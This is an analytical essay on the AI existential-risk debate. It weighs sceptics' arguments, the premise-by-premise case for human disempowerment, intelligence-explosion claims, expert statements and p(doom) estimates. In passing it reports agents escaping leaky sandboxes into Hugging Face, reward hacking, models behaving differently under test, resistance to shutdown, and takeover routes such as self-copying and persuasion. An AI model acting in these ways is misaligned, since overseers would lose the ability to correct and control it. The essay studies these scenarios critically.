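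In September 2026 Narayanan discussed a chart from Anthropic showing how much of its AI research its models now do. He argued that handing tasks to AI is not the same as automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. At many companies AI already writes nearly all the code, but they still need engineers, and they deliver software only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the work that is hard to specify, and he expects that work to slow down the rest.

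A standard formula shows how such a bottleneck works. If AI does a share p of the work instantly, the whole process becomes 1/(1 − p) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. At 100% there is no human bottleneck left. The argument is therefore reassuring while people do a substantial part of the work, but much less so as their share approaches zero. Narayanan accepts that human control could break down with "full" recursive self-improvement, and thinks regulating that would be better than limiting computing power. His position is therefore much closer to that of people who fear AI than the word "normal" suggests.

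The diffusion argument also applies better to benefits than to harms. In Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that bottlenecks delay both, especially where people want to integrate AI into the economy and get something useful from it. But an intruder needs a system to work only once, so he can skip the checks a hospital would have to make. Nor does the victim have to adopt the system, as when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. An AI that set out to kill everyone would still face the physical obstacles Xing describes, so the diffusion argument has to be combined with his to cover the worst outcomes.

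### Human error and human checkpoints

LeCun told Fortune that the break-in at Hugging Face was "totally preventable". He said the agents did what OpenAI had asked of them, and that the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning now at the French research institute Inria, also called it bad engineering when he spoke to Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. He said that chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong.

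Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this type of reasoning the Argument from Human Frailty, one of three arguments they collect from the press, rewrite as premises and a conclusion, and assess. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so he and his colleagues are not neutral judges.

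In one reconstruction of the sceptical argument, AI can threaten humanity only in combination with human failings such as ignorance, carelessness or malice. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the risk. People have good reasons to reduce them anyway, so there is little need to spend much on studying AI takeovers.

The last step does not follow, because people may have to study takeovers to find out which failings matter. An engineer can't decide how strong a sandbox should be without thinking about what the agent inside might try. Swoboda and colleagues add that if every careless decision counts as human frailty, then human frailty is to blame for any technological harm, and saying so is uninformative. LeCun's diagnosis may well be correct, but he also says that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, and that does not support having "zero concerns" about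 what they build next.

Swoboda and colleagues also assess the argument that humanity will have several chances to stop. Four practitioners, one of them at Google, made this case in detail in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023). They argue that one species drives another to extinction by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consumption, or by changing the environment, and that greater intelligence is not the deciding factor. They note that the spread of plants probably contributed to a mass extinction in the Late Devonian period, which killed many animals more intelligent than plants.

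AI currently depends on people for its electricity, chips and cables, and Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligence to recognise this and preserve humanity. It could do without us only if machines ran the entire supply chain, including the mines, ships, power stations and chip factories. Robotics lags well behind software, and each stage of such an economy would take a long time to build. People would see it happening and could refuse to continue. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues more simply that if a doomsday computer would be dangerous, we shouldn't build one.

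Swoboda and colleagues think these checkpoints would fail once a superintelligence existed, because it could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help, break into computer systems and store copies of itself in many places. They say stopping earlier is more promising, but people would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. They note that no leading laboratory joined the pause proposed in 2023. The mood has changed somewhat since then, and the Irish Times reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, backed calls in September 2026 to slow AI development.

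Their objection to the later checkpoints has the same weakness as Soares's reply. Both infer a long list of powers from the definition of superintelligence. The objection also does not address the strongest part of the case, which is that a system with a stolen fortune could buy chips only while people were still making them.

However, the dependence that Richards and colleagues describe would protect human lives better than human freedom. An AI that needed human workers would have a reason to keep them alive and under control, as farmers do with cattle. A permanent loss of human control would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

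Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator unconnected to the "normal technology" argument, thinks competition will keep AI in check. In a November 2026 debate, *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* (Shapira), he predicted recursive self-improvement within a year but put the probability of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He argued that many AI systems will compete in a market where someone has to pay for every data centre, so no single system can take control of the future. Competition might stop one AI from dominating the others, but it wouldn't ensure that humans kept any power. A probability of exactly zero is also impossible to defend, because evidence changes a probability by multiplying its odds, so no evidence could ever raise it above zero.

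### Distraction from present harms

Ng suggested in his letter that if regulators spend time on keeping AI from launching nuclear weapons, which no nuclear power has publicly considered allowing, they will have less time for privacy, transparency or monopolies. Richards and colleagues make the same point about governments, which pass a limited number of laws each year, and about researchers. They accept that extinction by AI is possible and want some research on it to continue. They object only to making it a global priority on a level with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

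Some sceptics compare the case for prioritising AI extinction risk to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. If extinction is infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes it outweigh every other problem. They also argue that researchers who accepted this reasoning would want to stop all AI research at once, and most don't. The comparison works against anyone who relies on infinite harm or minute probabilities, but not against someone who thinks the chance is 10%, because people take precautions against much smaller losses at that probability.

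Another of the three arguments that Swoboda and colleagues assess is that talk of extinction distracts from current harms. They break it down into four supposed effects of such talk: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it draws attention from current harms.

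Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the claims that talk of existential risk serves to attract investment or distracts from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear does. OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to keep staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. If so, that is hard to reconcile with a strategy of publicising the dangers. California's governor signed laws on deepfakes but vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there are some trade-offs, since removing prejudice from training data, for example, may help people now without reducing the risk of an AI takeover.

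This evidence is from 2023 and 2024, before Coxon's resignation in September 2026 put extinction at the centre of American politics. A news programme can't give the same evening to both extinction and surveillance, but legislators have years to deal with both. To show that concern about extinction distracts from other harms, someone would need to find laws or research on those harms that were set aside because of it. Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any in the period they studied.

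### Motive and expertise

Many sceptics suspect that the warnings serve the companies that issue them. Some allege regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it, often to keep out competitors. In Paris, LeCun described calls to restrict open models, which anyone can download and run, as an attempt to capture the market under the cover of ethics. Jensen Huang, who built Nvidia into the dominant maker of AI chips, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says about AI. He accused Amodei of thinking AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, which the company denied. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, also dismisses the warnings, even though his company was the victim of the July break-in.

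Another version concerns share offerings. Jordan told Cerf that AI companies preparing to sell shares to the public want to be able to excuse missed targets by telling shareholders they were busy saving humanity. The technology critic Paris Marx makes a broader financial case in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*. The timing fits, since Anthropic's offering took place on 19 November 2026, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. But a company about to sell shares has many reasons to attract attention, and saying that its product might kill people would not obviously appeal to investors.

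The sceptics contradict one another about whether warnings of existential risk help AI companies. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, believes that each new warning brings the companies billions more from investors. LeCun calls the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Neither offers a measurement of the effect.

Sceptics have commercial interests too. Nvidia earns more when companies build more AI. Hugging Face distributes open models and would suffer if governments restricted them. LeCun is selling an alternative to language models, and Ng runs businesses that teach and invest in AI. Khlaaf and Jordan are harder to dismiss on these grounds. Some of those who warn about AI have acted against their apparent interests. Jordan complained that employees who resign in protest keep their stock options, but Zvi reports that Coxon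 has pledged to donate his shares. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, said society should not accept a "handover" to AI and asked the industry to stop treating superintelligence as inevitable. A company's warning is poor evidence if the company would issue it whether or not it were true, but neither side's motives can make its claims about AI false.

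The dispute over expertise is more useful because it concerns what people need to know. Journalists often assume that those who build AI know best what it will do. Ball is dismayed by the lack of scrutiny and quotes Emily Bender's complaint that the news treats industry insiders as experts and puts critics in a "sceptics box". Jordan says that many of the worried young people at AI companies have never built a product for real users, and that Hinton hasn't founded a company that serves such users either. Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar who studies nuclear risk, told CNN that very few AI people know anything about nuclear weapons.

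A good estimate of the existential risk from AI would combine knowledge of machine learning with knowledge of fields such as biology and weapons. Experts in any one of these are not thereby qualified to judge the others, and running a successful product does not qualify anyone to judge any of them. Deferring to the most eminent practitioner does not solve the problem, because, as Swoboda and colleagues observe, Hinton and LeCun differ so widely that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

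### Gary Marcus on extinction by 2030

Marcus takes AI's dangers seriously but rejects the most alarming forecast. After Coxon told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might be gone in five years, Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers not to worry about that scenario. He doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over the world or will be anytime soon. He argues that even if they were, and were superintelligent and impossible to unplug, someone would still have to explain how they would kill every last person. Marcus says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. He considers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best attempt, but finds its account of the extinction itself weak. He thinks such writers underestimate people and know very little about how wars work.

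Marcus still worries about AI. He defended Coxon against attacks on his character and accepted that Coxon's account probably reflects what many people at the laboratories believe. In a companion post quoted by Talking Points Memo, he said Coxon was exaggerating what AI is likely to do soon, but called his description of the companies' thinking disconcerting and plausible. In October, Marcus predicted that AI will cause deaths and said that letting companies regulate themselves is not enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

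Marcus took a similar position in 2023. According to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), he signed the letter calling for a pause in AI development but not the statement on extinction two months later, and asked why people who believed in an existential risk were working on AI. Some of them would answer that others will build it anyway, and less carefully. Signing only the first letter is consistent, because a person can expect serious disasters and also expect humanity to recover from them. Talking Points Memo gives the example of a rogue AI that seizes the Pacific Northwest's power grid and locks everyone out. That would be catastrophic, but people would probably get the grid back.

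Much of Marcus's reassurance applies only to the near term. He writes that superintelligence is "presumably" coming eventually, and that none of the safety research sponsored by those who fear extinction has produced a working solution to the central problem. If he is right about both, today's systems won't kill everyone by 2030, but somebody still has to solve that problem before much more capable ones arrive.

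## The view that AI could end or disempower humanity

The central problem that Marcus says nobody has solved is how to make a system much more capable than people do what people intend. Those who think AI could end or disempower humanity build their case on it. Set out in steps, the case runs:

1. AI systems may come to exceed humans at most cognitive work, such as science, programming, planning and persuasion.
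2. Developers cannot yet reliably specify what such systems will pursue, or verify it before putting them to use.
3. Competition between companies and between countries leads people to use the systems anyway.
4. A very capable system that pursued the wrong thing could make itself impossible to correct.
5. So people could permanently lose control of their future, and possibly their lives.

The conclusion is only that this could happen. To estimate how likely it is, someone has to give each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiply them. Invented figures of 80%, 60%, 70% and 30% give about 10%. Changing only the 60% to 5% brings the result below 1%, so two people can agree on three of the four premises and still differ more than tenfold in their estimates. The calculation leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as people using AI to make weapons.

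### Exceeding human ability

Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system, but there is no known reason why human ability should be the upper limit. Programs have beaten the best human chess players for decades. The human brain had to evolve to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and neither constraint applies to a data centre.

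Some of the people trying to build such systems think they are close to succeeding. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of AI companies, Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, wrote that the leading laboratories have nearly reached AI that outperforms the most able humans by almost any measure of intelligence. He was describing his own industry's products, and a system can do well on such measures and still fail at ordinary work.

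The premise concerns future systems. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the best-known advocates of AI safety, stressed in AFP's *Doomsday tech* that existential fears are not about current AI. He considers human misuse, such as a terrorist attack planned with AI, the greater risk for the next year or two. Mistakes by current chatbots therefore do not refute his concern about later systems.

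Sceptics who think the technology is unsuited to the purpose reject this premise, often only in part. LeCun denies that language models will reach human-level intelligence but expects some other kind of AI to surpass it. Gopnik and her colleagues doubt that a system trained on what people have written can discover much that is new. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and reject the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent.

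### Aims that nobody can check

Training rewards whatever passes the developers' check. Suppose a company trains an agent to reduce open customer complaints. The agent can do this by solving customers' problems or by closing their complaints unread. If the check counts only open complaints, training strengthens both habits. A better check would catch this trick, but the developers have to think of the trick first, and a more capable system may find others they haven't thought of.

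Testing the finished system helps, but it reveals little about rare failures. If a system fails with probability p on each task, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 10,000 tests and a p of 0.03%, that chance is still about 5%. So a system that passes all 10,000 tests could still fail 300 times a day once it does a million tasks a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If a system could recognise tests and behaved differently during them, more tests of the same type would not help.

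Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on AI safety at Google, wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. His comment is one of several that akrolsmir (2026) copied into *Pacing the Frontier*, an unofficial record of the letter's signatures.

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, warned that people won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than they are, so training methods that depend on human judgement will stop working (quoted in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book). Three years later Samuel Marks of Anthropic said that researchers still had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

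Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic reply that their more powerful models also seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. They accept that the consequences can be worse when a more powerful model doesn't. Nolan reports that both companies hope future models will work out how to make their successors safe. That plan would work only if people could trust the AI doing the safety research or check its work. They could start with weaker systems whose results are easy to check, but nobody knows whether this approach would still work for superintelligence.

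LeCun and Jordan deny that any of these problems is beyond normal engineering, and they blame the break-in at Hugging Face on bad sandboxes. Andreessen rejects the premise because he thinks machines have no aims, which would leave nothing to specify or verify. But training made the agent more likely to close complaints unread, and that causes trouble whether or not anyone thinks the agent has an aim.

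### Competition

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the standard explanation of why the people building AI don't stop, even if they recognise these problems. The explanation is that they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

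Suppose two companies must each choose whether to slow down or race. Each values the outcome at 3 if both slow down, 1 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if it slows down alone. Racing is better for each company whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1, although both could have had 3 by slowing down.

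Different numbers would change the result, however. If a company feared disaster enough to value racing alone at 2 rather than 4, its best reply to a rival who slowed down would be to slow down too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. The companies could then keep an agreement out of self-interest, provided each believed the other would. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, seems to have this situation in mind when he writes that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the various laboratories can see that the others also want to slow down.

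Competitive pressure has already affected Anthropic's safety policy. In 2026 the company removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks of its models. AFP reports that it argued less cautious rivals would dominate the industry if it paused alone. Companies can resist this pressure, as OpenAI did when it halted training of its latest models in August, but that pause lasted only two weeks, a short time to solve a problem researchers have worked on for years.

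Pinker's advice not to build a doomsday computer and the argument that institutions adopt technology slowly both amount to rejecting this premise. The argument about slow adoption is weaker here than elsewhere, because an AI company can use a new model for its own research long before a hospital would consider using it.

### Losing the ability to correct a mistake

Engineers usually improve a technology by finding out what went wrong and fixing it. They cannot do this if the faulty system can prevent the repair. Shutdown would stop a system from finishing almost any task, so a capable system could have a reason to resist shutdown even without a survival instinct. This is an instance of instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give reasons for the same sub-goals.

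Russell told AFP that a future AI that treated humans as obstacles could use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or persuade people to start a nuclear war, perhaps by breaking into early-warning systems. He added that chimpanzees could not list all the ways in which humans might wipe them out. The analogy is a reason to be modest about predicting what a superior intelligence could do, but it doesn't show how much more intelligent than us an AI would have to be to pose such a threat. Humans also design AI systems and supply their electricity, which chimpanzees never did for humans.

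Most of the sceptics who ask for a route to extinction dispute this premise. Xing and Khlaaf point to physical obstacles, Marcus doubts that anything could kill everyone, and Richards and colleagues argue that AI will need human workers. These objections are strong against sudden extinction, though weaker against disempowerment, in which people stay alive and keep working but can no longer overrule the systems that run their economy and armies.

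Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models on human judgements, estimated in 2023 that there was a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future in that time at 46%. At least 26 percentage points of the larger figure must therefore come from futures in which most people survive, and showing that AI won't cause extinction would not rule those futures out.

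The premise that people could permanently lose control of AI has the least direct evidence. People have lost control of AI systems, but only temporarily. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI was still able to stop its training and tighten its controls. That may be because its agents were not capable enough to prevent it. A case of permanent loss would come too late to be useful as evidence.

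None of the four premises requires an AI system to be conscious, malicious or made of unusual material. A chess program outplays people without feeling anything. A badly designed check rewards the wrong behaviour in any system that learns from it, and the competitive pressure comes from people. Computer viruses have no malice of their own, but they are hard to remove once they have copied themselves onto many machines. Anyone using the linear-algebra argument to refute the case would have to show that matrix arithmetic cannot produce the necessary abilities or behaviour.

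### AI that does AI research

The case includes no estimate of how quickly any of this would happen. In 1964 I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote that the first machine smarter than humans would bring about an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Klainerman doubts this process, known as recursive self-improvement. If Good was right, people might have only months to check the new systems' goals and negotiate with their rivals.

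Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that this process may be near. Only thousands of people now do research on the most advanced AI. Because AI systems can be copied and run side by side, automating that work could add the equivalent of millions more. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that in August 2026 its systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. They also cite OpenAI's report in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days.

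Anthropic and OpenAI were both measuring themselves. Anthropic acknowledged in its September post on the pace of AI development that its own models had made the ratings. Help Net Security reported the same month that over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Anthropic's engineers also ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, but more code is not the same as more progress, and *When intelligence learns to invent itself* points out that this is an internal measure, not independent proof of an intelligence explosion.

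Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The bottleneck formula from the discussion of slow adoption may explain why. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole process would run 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. A doubling would require AI to do half the work. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps people with the tasks they still lead. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pre-training at Anthropic, wrote in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that the models' work had significantly increased the company's rate of progress, and that he wasn't sure where this would stop.

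CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes two readings of the same facts. Some observers see the start of Good's feedback loop, while others compare AI tools to spreadsheets, which replaced paper without taking over the accountant's job. The two groups disagree about whether people remain necessary. As of August 2026, people still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Lermen (2026), who reports the figure, advises reading public statements from commercial laboratories in context.

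Even full automation need not cause an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines the most extreme case, in which capability grows without limit by a fixed date. It shows that this is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, because the time each pass through the loop takes would have to shrink rapidly towards zero.

Suppose the first new generation of AI takes 12 months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The times 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on add up to 24 months, so infinitely many generations would fit into two years. But if training and testing a model always takes at least a month, only five generations would be finished in those two years, and one more would follow each month. A new generation every month would still give a government very little time to react.

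Chan and colleagues think preliminary evidence suggests that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. They also say an intelligence explosion is far from certain, and Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, lists obstacles they think could prevent one, including limited computing power and slow training runs. Klainerman and Arvind Narayanan give reasons to expect such obstacles to hold. If they are right, people will have more time, but they would still face the problem of controlling superintelligence if it arrived slowly.

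### What the public statements say

Many experts have signed warnings about AI, but the warnings make different claims. The best known is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, about the risk of extinction. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the heads of the leading American laboratories. The center says it kept the statement short to open up discussion and to show how many experts take the most severe risks seriously.

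The sentence contains no probability, date, mechanism or policy, and doesn't specify whether AI would act by itself or be used as a weapon. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* collects estimates from people who signed it. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind said "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" in 2011, Bengio said about 20% in 2023, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said more than 80%. The page is meant to alarm readers, and its editors chose whom to quote, but it shows that people with very different expectations signed the same sentence.

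The Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, as did Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. It has more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō collected for the same petition.

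Extinction appears only in the introduction to the statement, at the end of a list of concerns that starts with people becoming economically obsolete. Someone worried about jobs or civil liberties could sign it while considering extinction impossible. The statement also does not say who would judge whether a consensus exists or how anyone would enforce the ban. Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Because experts are so divided, the requirement would in practice stop development for a long time.

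The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026 and chaired by Bengio, assesses evidence, so its contributors did not endorse a demand or a common forecast. It treats the danger from future systems as disputed and gives no agreed probability of extinction. Citing it as proof that its 100 experts all believe in doom is therefore a misreading.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from July 2026, was signed by people inside the AI industry, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and senior researchers at Google and Meta. According to Axios, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The signatories warn of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated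 AI research. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, they want a way to slow this research but do not ask anyone to slow it.

The letter never mentions extinction. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi praises this omission because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. The signatories' comments show that they disagree about it. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called it "insane and suicidal" to build smarter-than-human AI under present conditions. Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were most likely. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that a careless attempt to slow AI down could do more harm than good, and signed so that any attempt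 would be well prepared.

The paper by Chan and colleagues followed on 28 September. It has more than 20 authors, including Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Clark and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. The company employees signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). LeCun took no part (HotNews.ro, *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*).

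Of the five texts, this one describes the danger most fully. It warns that superintelligent systems could irreversibly escape human control and "act to marginalize humanity", that AI could advance faster than society can adapt, and that a small technical lead could give one company or state decisive power. It recommends that governments place auditors inside AI companies, set speed limits on progress and prepare emergency plans. But its summary doesn't estimate the probability of an intelligence explosion or of human extinction, and someone could accept every recommendation while thinking that both are unlikely.

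### Estimates from individuals

Most actual probabilities come from individuals speaking for themselves. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on 7 September 2026, after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He said that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it but were locked in a race. He also claimed that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade ends.

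Evan Hubinger's support made the warning much more prominent. However, his estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction was for the next decade, to 2036, not for 2030, the date Marcus attacks. Hubinger added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. He is better placed to know this than the probability of extinction, because it concerns his own field of work.

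Hinton told BBC Newsnight that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate of the risk of human extinction, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. He has said 10–20% elsewhere, and in 2024 he said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%. Estimates that vary this much are rough expressions of worry. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that such percentages are "absolutely unscientific", and he is right that nobody derived them from measurements. But people still have to decide what to do about a danger with no track record, and a rough estimate at least shows how seriously the person giving it takes that danger.

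Estimates of p(doom), the industry's term for the probability of an AI catastrophe, are also hard to compare. Amodei's 25%, which Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* sets beside Hinton's figures, is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters people survive. Some estimates cover the period up to a fixed year, while Christiano's start from the invention of powerful AI. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* adds that one number combines a judgement about technology with a guess about how society will respond. Two researchers may agree completely about how dangerous superintelligence would be and still give different figures because only one expects governments to prevent it.

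### What a count of signatures leaves out

None of these warnings can show what AI researchers as a whole think. Estimating what share of a group holds an opinion requires knowing the group's size and what its silent members believe. A petition records only those who agreed to sign. A researcher who didn't sign may disagree, may never have seen the text, may dislike petitions or may worry about an employer's reaction. About 1,400 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by September, but that count can't show whether most of their colleagues agreed with them or thought they were being absurd.

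The people who sign also differ from those who don't. On 28 July akrolsmir counted 1,134 signatures, of which 533 (47%) came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic attracts people worried about AI, and it supplied the most names although Google employs far more people. Academics and engineers at ordinary businesses could not sign, because the letter was only for employees of the companies building the most advanced AI. Almost a quarter of the total, 267 people, signed anonymously, which suggests that some employees saw a risk in being named. Others may have found it easier to sign because their chief executive had done so.

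Adding the lists together would also count some people more than once. Hinton and Bengio signed both the 2023 sentence and the Statement on Superintelligence, then helped write the September paper. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, signed the 2023 sentence and *Pacing the Frontier* and co-wrote the same paper.

The signatures disprove the claim that only people ignorant of the mathematics fear AI. Hinton helped develop the methods for training neural networks, and Joseph runs the pre-training of Claude. Both know the mathematics, although their fear could still be mistaken.

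## Whether being "linear algebra" limits what a system can do

Hinton and Joseph could understand the mathematics of neural networks and still overlook something that follows from it. If the linear-algebra argument is sound, they have. Stripped to its core, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system performs only arithmetic.
2. Nothing that performs only arithmetic can endanger civilisation.
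3. So an AI system cannot endanger civilisation.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first is close enough to the truth. A language model multiplies, adds, compares and takes exponentials, and the tools an agent uses are ordinary programs, which a processor also runs as operations on binary numbers. People who fear AI accept all this. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, which people who say "it's just linear algebra" usually leave unstated.

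### Chess, malware and chemistry

A chess program performs only arithmetic. It works through sequences of possible moves, gives each resulting position a number, and picks the move with the best outcome if the opponent also plays well. Chess programs endanger no one, but they have beaten the best human players, so the second premise can't be defended on the grounds that arithmetic can't out-plan a person.

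The NotPetya malware shows that a calculation can do harm outside the computer running it. In June 2017 it spread from an infected update to Ukrainian accounting software into company networks around the world. It copied itself from machine to machine and encrypted their disks, using arithmetic on blocks of data, so that the owners could not recover their files. Ports and hospitals depended on those machines. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, and the White House later estimated the total damage at about $10 billion. People had written and released the program, and it never endangered civilisation.

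An accurate description of what happens inside a system can be a very poor guide to what the system can do. Most scientists would accept that a brain performs only chemistry, but human brains designed nuclear weapons, so a system that performs only chemistry can endanger civilisation. Dismissing the danger of AI because it performs only linear algebra relies on the same reasoning as dismissing the danger of brains because they perform only chemistry.

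Defenders of the slogan reply that brains are physical and mathematics is not. After Alberto Romero, who writes a newsletter about AI, published an essay against the slogan, a physicist among his readers objected that neural networks are static mathematical functions with no internal dynamics. The physicist argued that words such as "intelligence" lose their meaning when applied to abstract objects. The objection is partly right, since a function on paper does nothing. But the worry is about computers that evaluate the function, which draw power and send signals. When the computer runs an agent, each output also changes the next input, so the whole loop has dynamics even though the function stays fixed.

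A related objection is that simulating something doesn't produce its real effects, just as a simulated rainstorm gets no one wet. This objection doesn't apply when the product is something a computer can calculate. A calculated chess move is a real chess move, and a calculated command to delete a file deletes it once a computer executes the command.

No computer program has endangered civilisation so far, but that doesn't establish a limit on what programs can do. To establish one, a defender of the "just linear algebra" argument would have to name an ability that a catastrophe requires and show that arithmetic cannot provide it.

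### Descriptions at different levels

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) call the omission of that step the "Redescription Fallacy". A critic commits it by arguing that a system cannot have some capacity simply because its operations can be described in less abstract and more deflating terms. One could similarly argue that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. The inference is valid only if the critic adds evidence that hammers and strings, however arranged, cannot produce harmony.

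Millière and Buckner were discussing whether language models can serve as models of human cognition, but the same mistake appears in the debate about existential risk. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) identifies it in a third debate, in the claim that AI cannot be conscious because it is "just" doing something simple. By that logic, the paper notes, one could describe humans as just being selected to pass on their genes.

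The neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard account of how several descriptions of one system can all be true. His book *Vision* (1982) distinguishes three levels of description: the computational level covers what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. In his example, a cash register adds up prices. Its algorithm might be to add digits from right to left and carry, and its physical parts might be gears or a chip. Finding only gears inside the machine would not show that it cannot add.

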